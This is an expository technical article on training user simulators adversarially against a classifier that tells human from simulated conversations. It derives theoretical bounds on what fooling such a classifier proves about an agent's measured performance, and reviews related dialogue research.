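# Training simulated users against a classifier that tells human from simulated conversations, and using them to train conversational agents

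## The simulator, the discriminator and the agent

A user simulator is a model that plays the human side of a conversation with an agent, the chatbot or assistant being tested or trained. It takes the conversation so far, usually with a goal or profile for the user, and writes the user's next message. Early simulators followed hand-written rules, and most current ones are large language models. Adversarial training is one way to make them more lifelike. A second model, the discriminator, learns to tell recorded human conversations from simulated ones. The simulator earns a reward when the discriminator classifies its output as human, and the two models take turns training.

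Researchers simulate users for practical reasons. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), who built simulators for a mental health chatbot in *DIAL*, note that live testing takes time and money and may expose real people to a system that behaves badly. Training adds to the difficulty because reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries different actions and a reward strengthens those that worked, needs a great many conversations. Liu and Lane (2018), in *Adversarial Learning of Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models*, point out that users' ratings after a conversation are also inconsistent and often missing.

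The choice of simulator can change an agent's score considerably. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o as the assistant on 65 maths and programming tasks with different simulated users. It scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when a model trained on human messages did. The lower score may be closer to how the assistant would perform with human users, but no humans took part in the comparison, and the trained simulator often made demands that were not in the task, which could also have lowered the score.

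### Prompting and fine-tuning

The easiest way to build a simulator is to prompt an assistant model to act as a user. But developers have trained such models to be helpful, thorough and tidy, and a prompt doesn't remove that training. Naous and colleagues found prompted assistants too cooperative and very bad at ending a conversation. The assistants scored between about 1 and 15 on a 100-point measure of stopping where the real user stopped. When the other party said it didn't know the answer and asked for help, they went back to acting as assistants and answered their own question in roughly 20 to 60% of cases. Prompted assistants also reveal too much too soon. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) found that real users had revealed 56% of a task by the end of the first message, while prompted assistants had revealed 70 to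 77%.

The other usual way to build a simulator is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to predict recorded human turns word by word. Naous and colleagues took about 344,000 logged ChatGPT conversations, added a one-line summary of what the user wanted to each, and trained a model, UserLM-8b, to produce the user's side, including a special symbol for ending the conversation. UserLM-8b sounds much more like a person than prompted GPT-4o does. A commercial detector of AI text gave its opening messages an average score of 80 for human authorship, compared with 90 for real users and 3 for prompted GPT-4o.

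Fine-tuned simulated users, though, tend to lose track of the task, with some going off topic and others ending the conversation early. Gul and colleagues found that for most fine-tuned simulators, between 19 and 50% of turns did not help convey the task, compared with 7% for real users. They also found that by the end of a conversation, UserLM-8b had conveyed only about 68% of what it was supposed to ask for.

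The evidence on drift is mixed. Naous and colleagues tested whether simulated users keep to their original purpose when the assistant suggests doing something else. UserLM-8b did so 95% of the time, compared with 71% for prompted GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues also list goal drift as a weakness of prompting and fine-tuning as a remedy. The most likely explanation is that refusing a distraction is a different ability from keeping track of seven separate requirements while conveying them over five messages, and a model can have one without the other.

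There is also a general reason to expect SFT to go wrong in long conversations. During training the model always continues a history written by a human, but in use the history includes the model's own earlier turns, so a small oddity in one turn can leave it with an unfamiliar history in the next. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, describe this mismatch, known as exposure bias, for text generators in general. Adversarial training addresses it directly, because the discriminator judges what the simulator produces when continuing from its own output.

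### Learning from a classifier

The idea comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced and tried out on images. Two networks play a game over a single quantity:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $x$ is a real example drawn from the data distribution $p_{\text{data}}$. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$, drawn from a fixed distribution $p_z$, into a fake example $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ outputs a probability that its input is real. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many draws. $D$ is trained to maximize the expression by giving real examples probabilities near 1 and fakes probabilities near 0. $G$ is trained to minimize it, and because $G$ appears only in the second term, it can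 do so only by producing fakes that $D$ rates as real. For a user simulator, $x$ is a human conversation, $G(z)$ is a simulated one, and the randomness of sampling words takes the place of $z$.

In practice, training alternates between one or more updates of $D$ and one update of $G$. Early on, $D$ classifies nearly every fake correctly and with high confidence, so $\log(1-D(G(z)))$ is almost flat and gives $G$ little guidance. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore recommend training $G$ to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which gives a much stronger signal there.

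With images, a gradient passes back through $D$ to the generator and indicates how to change each pixel slightly to make the picture look more real. With text, the gradient can't pass through the chosen words to the generator, because a sentence is a string of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words). As Yu and colleagues point out, there is probably no token in the vocabulary that corresponds to a slight change in another. For example, no word is 2% of the way from "refund" to "replacement".

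Yu and colleagues got round this by treating the generator as a policy in the sense of reinforcement learning, that is, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible next actions. The discriminator's score becomes an ordinary reward, and nobody has to differentiate it. Policy-gradient training samples some output, scores it, and then shifts the model's parameters $\theta$ so that choices followed by high reward become more probable:

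$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \, Q_t\Big]$$

$J$ is the average reward, $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ is the probability the policy assigns to token $y_t$ given the preceding tokens, and $Q_t$ is the expected final reward after the policy chooses that token. The discriminator in *SeqGAN* can only score a finished text, so *SeqGAN* estimates $Q_t$ by completing the unfinished text several times and averaging the scores.

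Language models are now often trained with a policy-gradient method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and reinforces each one according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average, so it does not need a separate network to predict rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs only pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. It trains the model to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen earlier copy of the model. For a simulator, the discriminator can supply the preferences.

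A conversation is more than one piece of text, however, since somebody answers in between. The framework that fits this is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), from Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. The learner gets recordings of an expert acting in some environment and nothing else: no reward, and no chance to ask the expert questions. A discriminator looks at pairs of a situation $s$ and an action $a$, and learns which came from the expert. The learner's reward for each action is

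$$r(s,a) = -\log(1 - D(s,a))$$

where $D(s,a)$ is the probability that the pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon label the classes the other way round, so their $D$ is the probability of the learner, and $\log D$ is a cost to reduce.) An action that the discriminator rates at 0.1 earns 0.11, and one that it rates at 0.9 earns 2.30. The learner then maximises the sum over the whole sequence, which gives it a reason to avoid actions that look fine now but lead somewhere no expert would be. Their experiments were all simulated physics tasks. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, plain copying of recorded actions never got past 60% of the expert's performance, and GAIL matched the expert. On one simpler task, plain copying needed less data.

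For a simulated user, the expert is the population of human users in the real corpus. The situation is the user's goal plus the conversation up to the agent's latest reply, the action is the user's next message, and the environment is the agent, whose answer produces the next situation. SFT corresponds to plain copying of the expert. Training against a discriminator requires more than recordings, because the simulator has to talk to a working agent throughout. That agent is rarely the one in the recordings, and the difference can reveal which conversations are simulated. Gul and colleagues found that a discriminator given both sides of the conversation could separate real from simulated perfectly, from differences in the assistants' style alone, so they gave it only the user's turns.

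### One round of the loop

Suppose a shop wants a simulator of its customers. The exchange and numbers in this example are invented, but published systems use the same steps.

To start the round, the simulator, already fine-tuned on the shop's chat logs, receives a goal and generates the customer's side of a conversation. Here the customer's new kettle arrived with a cracked lid, and they want a replacement sent to a new address. The simulator opens with "Hello! I recently purchased a kettle and unfortunately the lid arrived cracked. Could you please send a replacement?" The agent apologises and asks for the order number, and the simulator writes "40718, the grey one". When the agent asks where to send the replacement, the simulator answers "Thank you so much for your wonderful assistance!" and leaves without giving the new address.

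The discriminator, trained on equal numbers of real and simulated chats, then estimates the probability that the customer is human. It does this after each user message, and the three estimates are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.12.

These probabilities then have to become rewards. The GAIL formula gives 0.11, 0.36 and 0.13. All three are positive, so unless something offsets it a simulator can collect more reward just by talking longer. Zhu and colleagues score each message by how much it changed the discriminator's mind:

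$$r_t = \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} - \log\frac{p_{t-1}}{1-p_{t-1}}$$

with $p_t$ the probability of a human after message $t$. Starting from an even 0.5, the kettle conversation earns −2.20, +1.35 and −1.15. The terms cancel when added up, leaving only the difference between the first verdict and the last, so length by itself earns nothing. The formula also shows where the damage was done: mostly in the polished opening, and then in the gushing farewell.

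The trainer then updates the simulator. With GRPO, it would run perhaps eight conversations from the same goal and reinforce those that looked more human than the group's average. With DPO, as Zhu and colleagues use it, the trainer samples eight alternatives for each of the lowest-scoring messages. One alternative opening might be "hi my kettle came w a cracked lid, can you send another", which the discriminator scores at 0.62, a reward of +0.49. This becomes the preferred response, and the polished opening becomes the rejected one. Zhu and colleagues keep a pair only if the preferred message's reward is positive and the rejected message's is negative.

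Last, before the next round begins, the discriminator trains again on real chats and on new ones from the updated simulator. The old discriminator had learned to detect a simulator that wrote brochure-like prose, so lower-case letters and a missing "please" may now be enough to pass. Further training against it would produce simulated customers who all write in the same clipped way. The new discriminator can learn that real customers vary, or that real customers who want a parcel eventually say where they live. UserLM-2.0, the simulator that Gul and colleagues trained, comes from such a loop, with additional rewards for conveying the task.

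### Adding the agent

So far the agent answers the simulator but doesn't learn. Many projects, including those of Zhu and colleagues and Gul and colleagues, stop there because they want a simulator for testing agents. *TRACER* (2026) also trains its simulator against a fixed assistant, though its reward comes from comparing the simulated conversation with a matching human one. A simulator trained this way may have learned to respond naturally only to that particular assistant.

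*MIMESIS* (2026) describes training a simulator on human conversations and task feedback, fixing its parameters, and then updating the agent to earn as much task reward as possible in conversations with it. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that trained simulators produce better assistants than prompted ones. However, an agent trained with one simulator may learn that simulator's quirks. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) checked for this by pairing each trained assistant with simulators it had not been trained with. The assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulator earned the highest reward with every one of them. This makes it less likely that the assistant's advantage comes from one simulator's quirks, but it could still come from quirks that all simulators share.

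Liu and Lane used the same three parts, but their discriminator judged the agent rather than the simulated user. It learned to tell successful human agents' conversations from the machine agent's, and the machine agent earned reward for resembling a successful human agent. Their simulator, which played users searching for restaurants, was already finished, so this training did not make it more realistic.

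The most ambitious design trains all three together. The simulator learns to pass as human, the discriminator learns to detect it, and the agent learns from conversations with the current simulator. In GAIL's terms, the simulator's environment now changes during training, because each improvement in the agent changes the replies the simulator receives. The real corpus stays fixed and records how people talked to older agents, so the more the new agent differs from those, the less relevant evidence the discriminator has.

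Published systems come close to this in different ways. *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026) trains a simulated client and a coach jointly, as two players in one reinforcement learning problem. According to the paper, this exposes the coach to increasingly difficult conversations. *EAU* (2026) trains the agent by reinforcement learning while a supervising model uses the results to edit the simulator's program, so the simulator can adapt without being a learned model.

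Training everything at once is attractive because it can produce what researchers call an auto-curriculum, a sequence of training tasks that arises from competition between the learners rather than from a designer's schedule. If a simulated customer is rewarded whenever the agent fails, an agent that has mastered simple refunds will soon meet harder cases, such as a complaint involving two orders and a gift card, without anyone having to write them. A realism reward alone pulls the simulator towards the mix of customers in the corpus, including the easy ones, however good the agent has become, so the simulator needs a further reward term to favour difficult cases.

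## What fooling a discriminator proves

When a discriminator can only guess whether a conversation came from a real or a simulated user, how much this proves depends on how good the discriminator is. If even the best possible discriminator can only guess, the simulated users are as good as real ones for measuring the same agent. The discriminators people train in practice support much weaker conclusions, and weaker still when conversations are long or the agent changes.

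### The best possible discriminator

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a real user and the agent produce the conversation $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that the simulator and the same agent produce it. The discriminator trains on equal numbers of real and simulated conversations. For any single conversation, its output $D(x)$ affects the GAN objective only through

$$p(x)\log D(x) + q(x)\log(1-D(x))$$

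The derivative with respect to $D(x)$ is $p(x)/D(x) - q(x)/(1-D(x))$. It is zero, and the expression is at its maximum, when

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

A conversation that is three times as common among real users as among simulated ones therefore gets 0.75, and one that is equally common in both gets 0.5.

Goodfellow and colleagues, who proved this, then substituted $D^*$ into the objective and found that the generator is left to minimise $-\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)$. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical, so the generator can fool the best discriminator completely only by reproducing the real distribution exactly. They also proved that training reaches this point if both networks have unlimited capacity and the discriminator reaches its optimum before every update of the generator. Real training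 meets neither condition and may not converge.

To get an accuracy out of the best discriminator, let it label a conversation real whenever $p(x) > q(x)$ and simulated otherwise. (*Robust GANs against Dishonest Adversaries* is one place where this rule appears in its own right: the 2018 paper replaces the logarithm in the objective with certain other functions and proves that the optimal discriminator then outputs only 0 or 1, by exactly this comparison.) On balanced data, the rule is right with probability

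$$\frac12\sum_x \max(p(x),q(x)) = \frac12 + \frac12\,\mathrm{TV}(p,q), \qquad \mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \frac12\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|$$

because the larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

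Suppose that real and simulated customers of the shop in the earlier example differ only in how their conversations end. The numbers are invented.

| How the conversation ends | Real customers | Simulated customers | $D^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks the agent and leaves | 50% | 70% | 0.42 |
| Leaves without a word | 30% | 25% | 0.55 |
| Repeats the complaint | 20% | 5% | 0.80 |

The best discriminator labels customers who say thank you as simulated and all others as real. It correctly labels 50% of the real customers and 70% of the simulated ones, so its accuracy is 60% and the total variation distance is 0.20, which is also the difference in how often the two groups say thank you.

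### From accuracy to an agent's score

Now let $f(x)$ be any outcome scored from 0 to 1, such as whether the agent solved the problem, or the mark that a grader would give the conversation. The difference between its average over real conversations and its average over simulated ones is $\sum_x f(x)(p(x)-q(x))$. No scoring rule can make this sum larger than the rule that gives 1 wherever $p(x) > q(x)$ and 0 everywhere else, and that rule makes it exactly TV. The same argument with the signs reversed covers the other direction, so

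$$|\mathbb{E}_p[f] - \mathbb{E}_q[f]| \le \mathrm{TV}(p,q)$$

If the best possible accuracy is 60%, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.20, and an agent's success rates with simulated and real users differ by at most 20 percentage points. The shop's error reaches this limit if it counts a thank-you as success, because the agent then succeeds in 70% of simulated conversations and 50% of real ones. If the shop instead counts any conversation in which the customer doesn't repeat the complaint, the rates are 95% and 80%, an error of 15 points.

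This guarantee is strong because nobody has to decide in advance which outcome to measure. It is weaker for comparing two agents, because the errors can add up. If the TV is 0.20 for each agent, the simulator may overstate one agent's result by 20 points and understate the other's by 20, so an agent that leads by 30 points in simulation could be worse with real users. To be sure that an apparent 2-point improvement has the right sign, a developer would want the TV below 0.01 for both agents, which means that the best possible discriminator would be right less than 50.5% of the time.

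The outcome also has to be one that the conversation determines. The chat log doesn't record whether the replacement kettle arrived or whether the customer ever shopped there again, so both outcomes could differ completely between two identical sets of transcripts.

### A lower bound where an upper bound is needed

Nobody can compute $D^*$, because nobody knows $p(x)$. What a developer has is a trained discriminator with some accuracy $a$ on conversations held back from training. That discriminator is one rule among all possible rules, so it can't beat the best one. Hence $a \le \frac12 + \frac12\mathrm{TV}$, or

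$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) \ge 2a - 1$$

High accuracy is therefore solid evidence of a difference. If a discriminator is right 80% of the time, the TV is at least 0.60, though the difference may lie in something harmless like punctuation. But a developer who wants to trust the simulator needs to know that the TV is small, and the inequality gives only a lower bound. An accuracy of 50% shows only that the TV is at least zero, which is true of any simulator.

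In the shop example, a discriminator that reads only the opening message would score exactly 50%, and the agent's success rate would still be wrong by 20 points. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) gives the extreme case of a class of discriminators that any simulator can fool, because they assign the same number to everything.

A developer can train a fresh discriminator on the finished simulator's output. If it does better than the old one, the lower bound goes up. If it also fails, that is some evidence that the difference is small. The strength of that evidence depends on how powerful the discriminator was and how much data it had, which the theorem doesn't cover and the developer has to judge. It also depends on the size of the test. With 400 held-out conversations, chance alone can move an accuracy near 50% by about 5 points in either direction,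 which is 10 points of TV.

### What a limited discriminator can guarantee

A more modest guarantee does survive. Consider a whole class $\mathcal{F}$ of discriminators, for example all the networks of a certain design, and suppose that the simulator fools every one of them to within $\epsilon$:

$$\sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \big(\mathbb{E}_q[f] - \mathbb{E}_p[f]\big) \le \epsilon$$

Here sup means the largest value over the class. If $\mathcal{F}$ also contains $-f$ for each function $f$, then real and simulated averages agree to within $\epsilon$ for every function in the class. These averages are called moments, and making them agree is called moment matching. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses moment matching to analyse imitation learning as a game in which the learner picks a behaviour and the discriminator picks the function on which the learner and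 the expert differ most. The learner never finds out the expert's reward, but if that reward is in the class, matching every moment also matches the expert's average reward.

How useful a match is to a tester therefore depends largely on whether the class can express the outcome that the test will measure. Xu and colleagues show that it is enough for the outcome to be a weighted sum of functions in the class, in which case the error is at most $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose a class can measure the number of messages and the share of messages that contain a question, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the simulator matches both averages to within 0.01. The average of an outcome equal to three times the first measure minus twice the second is then off by at most 0.05. The match implies nothing about whether customers give a correct address, because that depends on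 neither measure.

A richer class of discriminators needs more conversations before its results on a sample hold for the whole population, because a flexible enough discriminator can find accidental differences between any two samples. In the bound that Xu and colleagues derive, a richer class needs smaller weights to express the outcome but has a larger sampling error. In their experiments with simulated walking robots, a moderate penalty on how sharply the discriminator's output could change worked better than no penalty or a heavy one.

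Another gap between this theory and practice is that fooling one trained discriminator is much easier than fooling its whole class. Training produces a single member of $\mathcal{F}$, and another member with the same architecture but different weights may detect what it missed.

A simulator can fool the whole class of discriminators and still produce very little variety. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved that discriminators with $n$ parameters can't distinguish the real distribution from one with only about $n/\epsilon^2$ different examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. "Can't distinguish" means that no such discriminator gains more than $\epsilon$ in the training objective.

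To see why, suppose a generator only repeats $m$ real conversations drawn at random. For any one discriminator, the average output over these $m$ is probably close to the average over all real conversations, and the probability of being off by more than $\epsilon$ shrinks exponentially as $m\epsilon^2$ grows. The number of meaningfully different discriminators with $n$ parameters is also limited, roughly exponential in $n$. Once $m$ is larger than about $n/\epsilon^2$, the probability is small even when added up over all these discriminators, so very likely all of them are off by less than $\epsilon$. Showing the discriminator more real conversations doesn't help, because it is limited by its size.

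The best possible discriminator could store the $m$ conversations and label any conversation that matches one of them simulated. If real conversations are varied enough, it would be right nearly every time. So the total variation distance can be close to 1 even when every discriminator of the given size does little better than guessing.

The discriminator that Gul and colleagues trained has 395 million parameters. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the theorem's formula gives about 40 billion conversations, while their whole corpus has about 200,000. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a simulator with a hundred stock complaints would fool such a discriminator, but it does show that fooling a discriminator doesn't guarantee variety. With enough data, a small distance measured on the training sample carries over to new conversations. However, the proof of this again requires about $n/\epsilon^2$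 conversations, so the result doesn't help a developer who has 200,000. Both figures are what the proofs require, and in practice a trained discriminator may generalise from far less data, or be fooled by a simulator with far less variety than the theorem assumes.

A lack of variety matters to a tester because the missing users are mostly rare ones. If one customer in 5,000 is trying to cancel an order for someone who has died, a simulator with a thousand kinds of customer will probably never produce that conversation, so an agent that handles it terribly will still seem to work well. Such failures barely change the agent's average performance, but the shop may care about them a great deal.

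### Errors over a long conversation

Small errors in single messages can add up. Suppose that, whatever has happened in the conversation so far, the simulator's distribution over next messages differs from real users' by a TV of 0.02. A discriminator judging one message at a time, given the same history, would be right at most 51% of the time. Over ten messages, the TV between whole conversations can reach $1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.18$, which would let a discriminator judging whole conversations be right up to 59% of the time.

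The effect on the outcome may be worse than this if a simulated user that goes wrong never recovers. For example, a simulated customer might have a 2% chance at each turn of forgetting the purpose of the conversation, and never remember it, so that every turn from then on is wasted. The expected number of wasted turns is then about 1.0 in a ten-turn conversation and 3.7 in a twenty-turn one. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the waste because there are twice as many chances to forget and, on average, twice as many turns left to waste.

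SFT is poorly suited to preventing this because of exposure bias, the mismatch between the recorded histories used in training and the histories the simulator generates itself. Swamy and colleagues show how much damage this can do with a problem they call CLIFF, in which a single mistake leaves the learner stuck for good. For example, suppose conversations last 20 turns and a simulated user abandons its goal in the opening message 20% of the time, but continues perfectly from any later point in a real conversation. Its average error on the recordings is only 1% per turn, because it makes no errors on the other 19 turns. When it generates its own conversations, one in five is off-goal from beginning to end, an average of 4 wasted turns per conversation.

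When a discriminator is run on the simulator's own conversations, its input includes all of those wasted turns. If the average discrepancy on this measure is 1% per turn, the simulator can abandon its goal in only 1% of conversations, and the average loss is 0.2 turns. More generally, Swamy and colleagues show that an error of $\epsilon$ per turn over $T$ turns can produce a loss of up to the order of $\epsilon T^2$ for methods that learn only from recordings, and of $\epsilon T$ for methods that match rewards on the learner's own output, a group in which they include GAIL.

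This advantage is real but easy to overrate, because the two $\epsilon$s measure different things and the adversarial one is harder to make small. Swamy and colleagues also prove that when mistakes are irreversible, an error rate of $\kappa$ in even a single situation can create a performance gap on the order of $\kappa T^2$ with either training method. To keep the gap proportional to $T$, the learner has to make mistakes less often as conversations get longer. They also point out that the adversarial learner has to search over whole sequences of actions. With 10 possible messages at each of 5 turns, there are 100,000 sequences, compared with 50 separate choices for a learner that takes the recorded history as given.

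So far the simulator has been the learner. Someone who wants to test or train an agent will think of it as part of the agent's environment: the agent replies, and the simulator determines what situation the agent faces next. Xu and colleagues analyse learned environments in just this sense. They ask how far an agent's total reward in the learned environment can be from its total reward in the true one. If the environment model comes from supervised prediction, the error is at most

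$$\sqrt2\,R\,H^2\sqrt{\epsilon_m} + 2\sqrt2\,R\,H^2\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}$$

and if it comes from adversarial training, at most

$$2\sqrt2\,R\,H\sqrt{\epsilon_m} + 2\sqrt2\,R\,H^2\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}$$

$R$ is the largest reward, positive or negative, that a single turn can bring. $H$ is the effective number of turns, defined through a discount that makes later rewards count for less. $\epsilon_m$ is the model's error, and $\epsilon_\pi$ is the difference between the agent under test and the agent that collected the data. In the term for the model's error, the bound for adversarial training has $H$ where the bound for supervised prediction has $H^2$. With $R = 1$ and $\epsilon_m = 0.0001$, that term is 1.41 for supervised prediction and 0.28 for adversarial training when $H$ is 10, and 5.66 and 0.57 when $H$ is 20.

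These formulas assume that the numbers of situations and actions are finite and that the true reward function is available, so only the environment has to be learned. They also treat the errors as exact population averages, without accounting for limited samples. As in the analysis by Swamy and colleagues, $\epsilon_m$ means something different in each bound. For supervised prediction, it is the average error in predicting the next situation in real data. For adversarial training, it is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between real and simulated transitions, where a transition consists of a situation, the agent's action and the next situation. Only the best possible discriminator measures that divergence correctly, so a developer with a trained discriminator doesn't know what value of $\epsilon_m$ to use.

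The term for the changed agent contains $H^2$ in both bounds and soon dominates them. With $R = 1$ and $H = 10$, total rewards lie between −10 and 10, so no estimate can be wrong by more than 20. The second term alone exceeds 20 once $\epsilon_\pi$ is above 0.005. Here $\epsilon_\pi$ is an upper limit, in *every* situation, on the Kullback–Leibler divergence (another measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the new agent's choices and the old agent's. A value of 0.005 allows only a very slight change of behaviour, and if the new agent ever does something the old one never did, the divergence is infinite. For any agent that training has noticeably changed, the bound is therefore larger than the largest possible error. The experiments don't settle the matter either, because Xu and colleagues evaluated only the policy that had collected the data. For that policy, they found that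 adversarially trained environment models gave smaller errors than supervised ones on three simulated robotics tasks.

### When the agent changes

Suppose the agent in the shop's chat logs makes an error, such as looking up the wrong order, in 1% of conversations. Real customers leave as soon as this happens, while simulated customers always correct the agent politely and carry on. In every other respect the simulator behaves exactly like real customers, and no customer leaves early for any other reason.

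Real and simulated conversations now differ only in the 1% that contain an error, so the TV is 0.01. The best discriminator labels early departures real and everything else simulated, and it is right 50.5% of the time. By the bound above, this agent's success rate with the simulator is within one percentage point of its real success rate. In most experiments 50.5% would look like guessing, but counting early departures would show about ten in a thousand real conversations and none in the simulated ones.

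Now the shop tries a new agent that makes an error in 30% of conversations. Real customers leave after every error, so the agent succeeds 70% of the time. Simulated customers always give it a second chance, and if it always uses that chance well, it succeeds 100% of the time. The simulator then overstates the agent's success rate by 30 percentage points, even though it hasn't changed since it passed the best test there is.

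The arithmetic behind this is general. The probability of a conversation is a product of the user's choices and the agent's. If users respond only to what has happened in the conversation so far, replacing the old agent with a new one multiplies the probability of conversation $x$ by the same factor for real and simulated users:

$$w(x) = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

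where $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability that an agent gives reply $a_t$ after the history $h_t$. The TV with the new agent is then

$$\frac12\sum_x w(x)\,|p(x)-q(x)|$$

so each difference between real and simulated users counts $w(x)$ times as much as before. In the shop, $w$ is 30 for conversations with an error, and the TV goes from 0.01 to 0.30. The formula needs the old agent to have had at least some chance of giving every reply that the new one gives. If the old agent never made errors at all, the simulator's reaction to them could be anything, and even a perfect match with the logs would be no evidence about it.

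More adversarial training on the same logs won't improve this simulator much. With GRPO, the trainer might run eight conversations from one goal, and if the old agent still supplies the replies, there is only an 8% chance that any of the eight contains an error. Even when one does, the simulated customer stays, and reinforcement learning can't strengthen a behaviour that never occurs. Collecting real conversations with an agent that makes more mistakes would be more useful. If the logged agent had made errors in 10% of conversations, the same fault would have produced a TV of 0.10 and a best possible discriminator accuracy of 55%, and raising the error rate to 30% would have only tripled the TV.

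Training an agent against the simulator is riskier than testing one, because training pushes the agent towards whatever the simulator rewards. If simulated customers forgive every error, an agent that answers fast and carelessly faces no penalty, and training may well produce the kind of agent that the simulator is most misleading about. *ConvApparel* (2026) proposes a direct check called counterfactual validation, which tests whether simulated users still behave realistically with a system that behaves differently from the one in their training data.

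### What the discriminator reads

So far $x$ has been the whole conversation, but a developer can show the discriminator only an extract. The TV between two sets of extracts is never larger than the TV between the full conversations, so hiding part of the conversation can make the simulator look more realistic but never less. The guarantee for the best discriminator then covers only outcomes that can be determined from the extracts. Gul and colleagues show their discriminator the user's messages and the goal, while Zhu and colleagues show theirs both sides of the conversation and background on the user.

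If the discriminator reads only the user's messages, "real" means that they look like a real user's messages on their own. Suppose the agent asks where to send the kettle, and the simulated customer replies "40718, the grey one". A real customer could write that message, and without seeing the question, the discriminator may be unable to detect that the reply doesn't answer it.

Reading both sides exposes this kind of mistake, but it also exposes the agent. For the best discriminator, the log-odds that a conversation is real split into two sums:

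$$\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \sum_t \log\frac{p(u_t \mid h_t)}{q(u_t \mid h_t)} + \sum_t \log\frac{\pi_{\text{logged}}(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{current}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

Here $u_t$ is a user message, $a_t$ is an agent reply, and $h_t$ is the conversation before that message or reply. The simulator controls only the terms for the user's messages. If the simulator talks to the same agent that appears in the logs, the agent's terms are all zero and only the user's terms contribute to the realism reward. Otherwise the simulator also gains or loses reward for the agent's style.

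Hiding the agent's replies from the discriminator removes the most obvious signs that the agent has changed, but some remain in the user's messages because users react to what the agent does. For example, customers ask a terse agent more follow-up questions than a thorough one. If a simulator trained on a terse agent's logs reproduces real customers perfectly, it will correctly ask a thorough agent fewer follow-up questions than the customers in the logs asked. A discriminator that reads only user messages can use this difference to identify it as simulated. The realism reward would then push the simulator to behave less like a real customer of the new agent, by asking questions that the agent has already answered.

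Without access to the user's goal, the discriminator can check only whether the simulator produces a realistic mix of conversations overall. Suppose half the customers want a refund and half want a replacement, and the simulator always asks for the opposite of what its goal specifies. The mix is still half and half, so even the best discriminator can only guess without the goal, but with it can be right every time.

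How real users write also depends on circumstances that the chat logs don't record, such as needing a kettle by Friday or having already complained twice by phone. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) treats the general version of this problem, in which the functions to be matched depend on a context missing from the data, so they can't be evaluated directly. A simulator could get the overall share of impatient customers right but make the wrong customers impatient, and a discriminator trained on the logs would have no record of the customers' circumstances to check this against.

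## Experiments with small networks, 2017 to 2023

The user simulator that seems to have been the first trained against a discriminator had about 14,000 parameters, and its discriminator had about 8,000. Language-model simulators have since replaced such networks, and UserLM-2.0's discriminator is roughly 50,000 times larger. But small networks take little compute to train, so researchers could train dozens of agents on different simulators and compare them, and the method's main difficulties showed up early.

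The technique came from chatbot research. In *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, Jiwei Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017) trained a network to reply to lines from film subtitles and a discriminator to tell its replies from human ones. They trained the first network with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, using the discriminator's score as the reward. A single score for a whole reply applies equally to every word, so if a reply starts well and ends in nonsense, training makes the good opening less likely too. To address this, they also rewarded partial replies.

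The generator also learns from low scores which replies are bad, but not what a good one looks like, and a network choosing among thousands of words is unlikely to find a good reply by chance. To keep training from collapsing, the researchers mixed human replies back in with a positive reward. Dockes (2021) reports in *Building a Conversational User Simulator Using Generative Adversarial Networks* that human judges preferred the resulting generator to a network trained by maximum likelihood, the same objective as SFT.

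### Discriminators that reward the agent

Task-oriented agents help users book or find something. Researchers who built them first used discriminators to judge the agent. Liu and Lane did this to avoid depending on users' ratings. They used DSTC2, a public collection of 3,235 telephone conversations in which callers seek a restaurant by area, price and type of food. The agent and the discriminator were both LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a sequence step by step and keep a running summary. For the simulated user, they built another network using the design from their 2017 work on training agent and simulator jointly.

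After 6,000 practice conversations with the discriminator's score as its reward, the agent's success rate was 7.4% higher than after supervised training alone. A hand-designed reward, which gave points for preferences understood and requests answered, raised it by only 4.2%. (Liu and Lane don't state whether these are percentage points.) Success rates also varied more during training with the adversarial reward, because the discriminator kept changing. The method still needed labels, because the discriminator needed examples of successful conversations. With 100 or 250 examples, the agent gained little or nothing.

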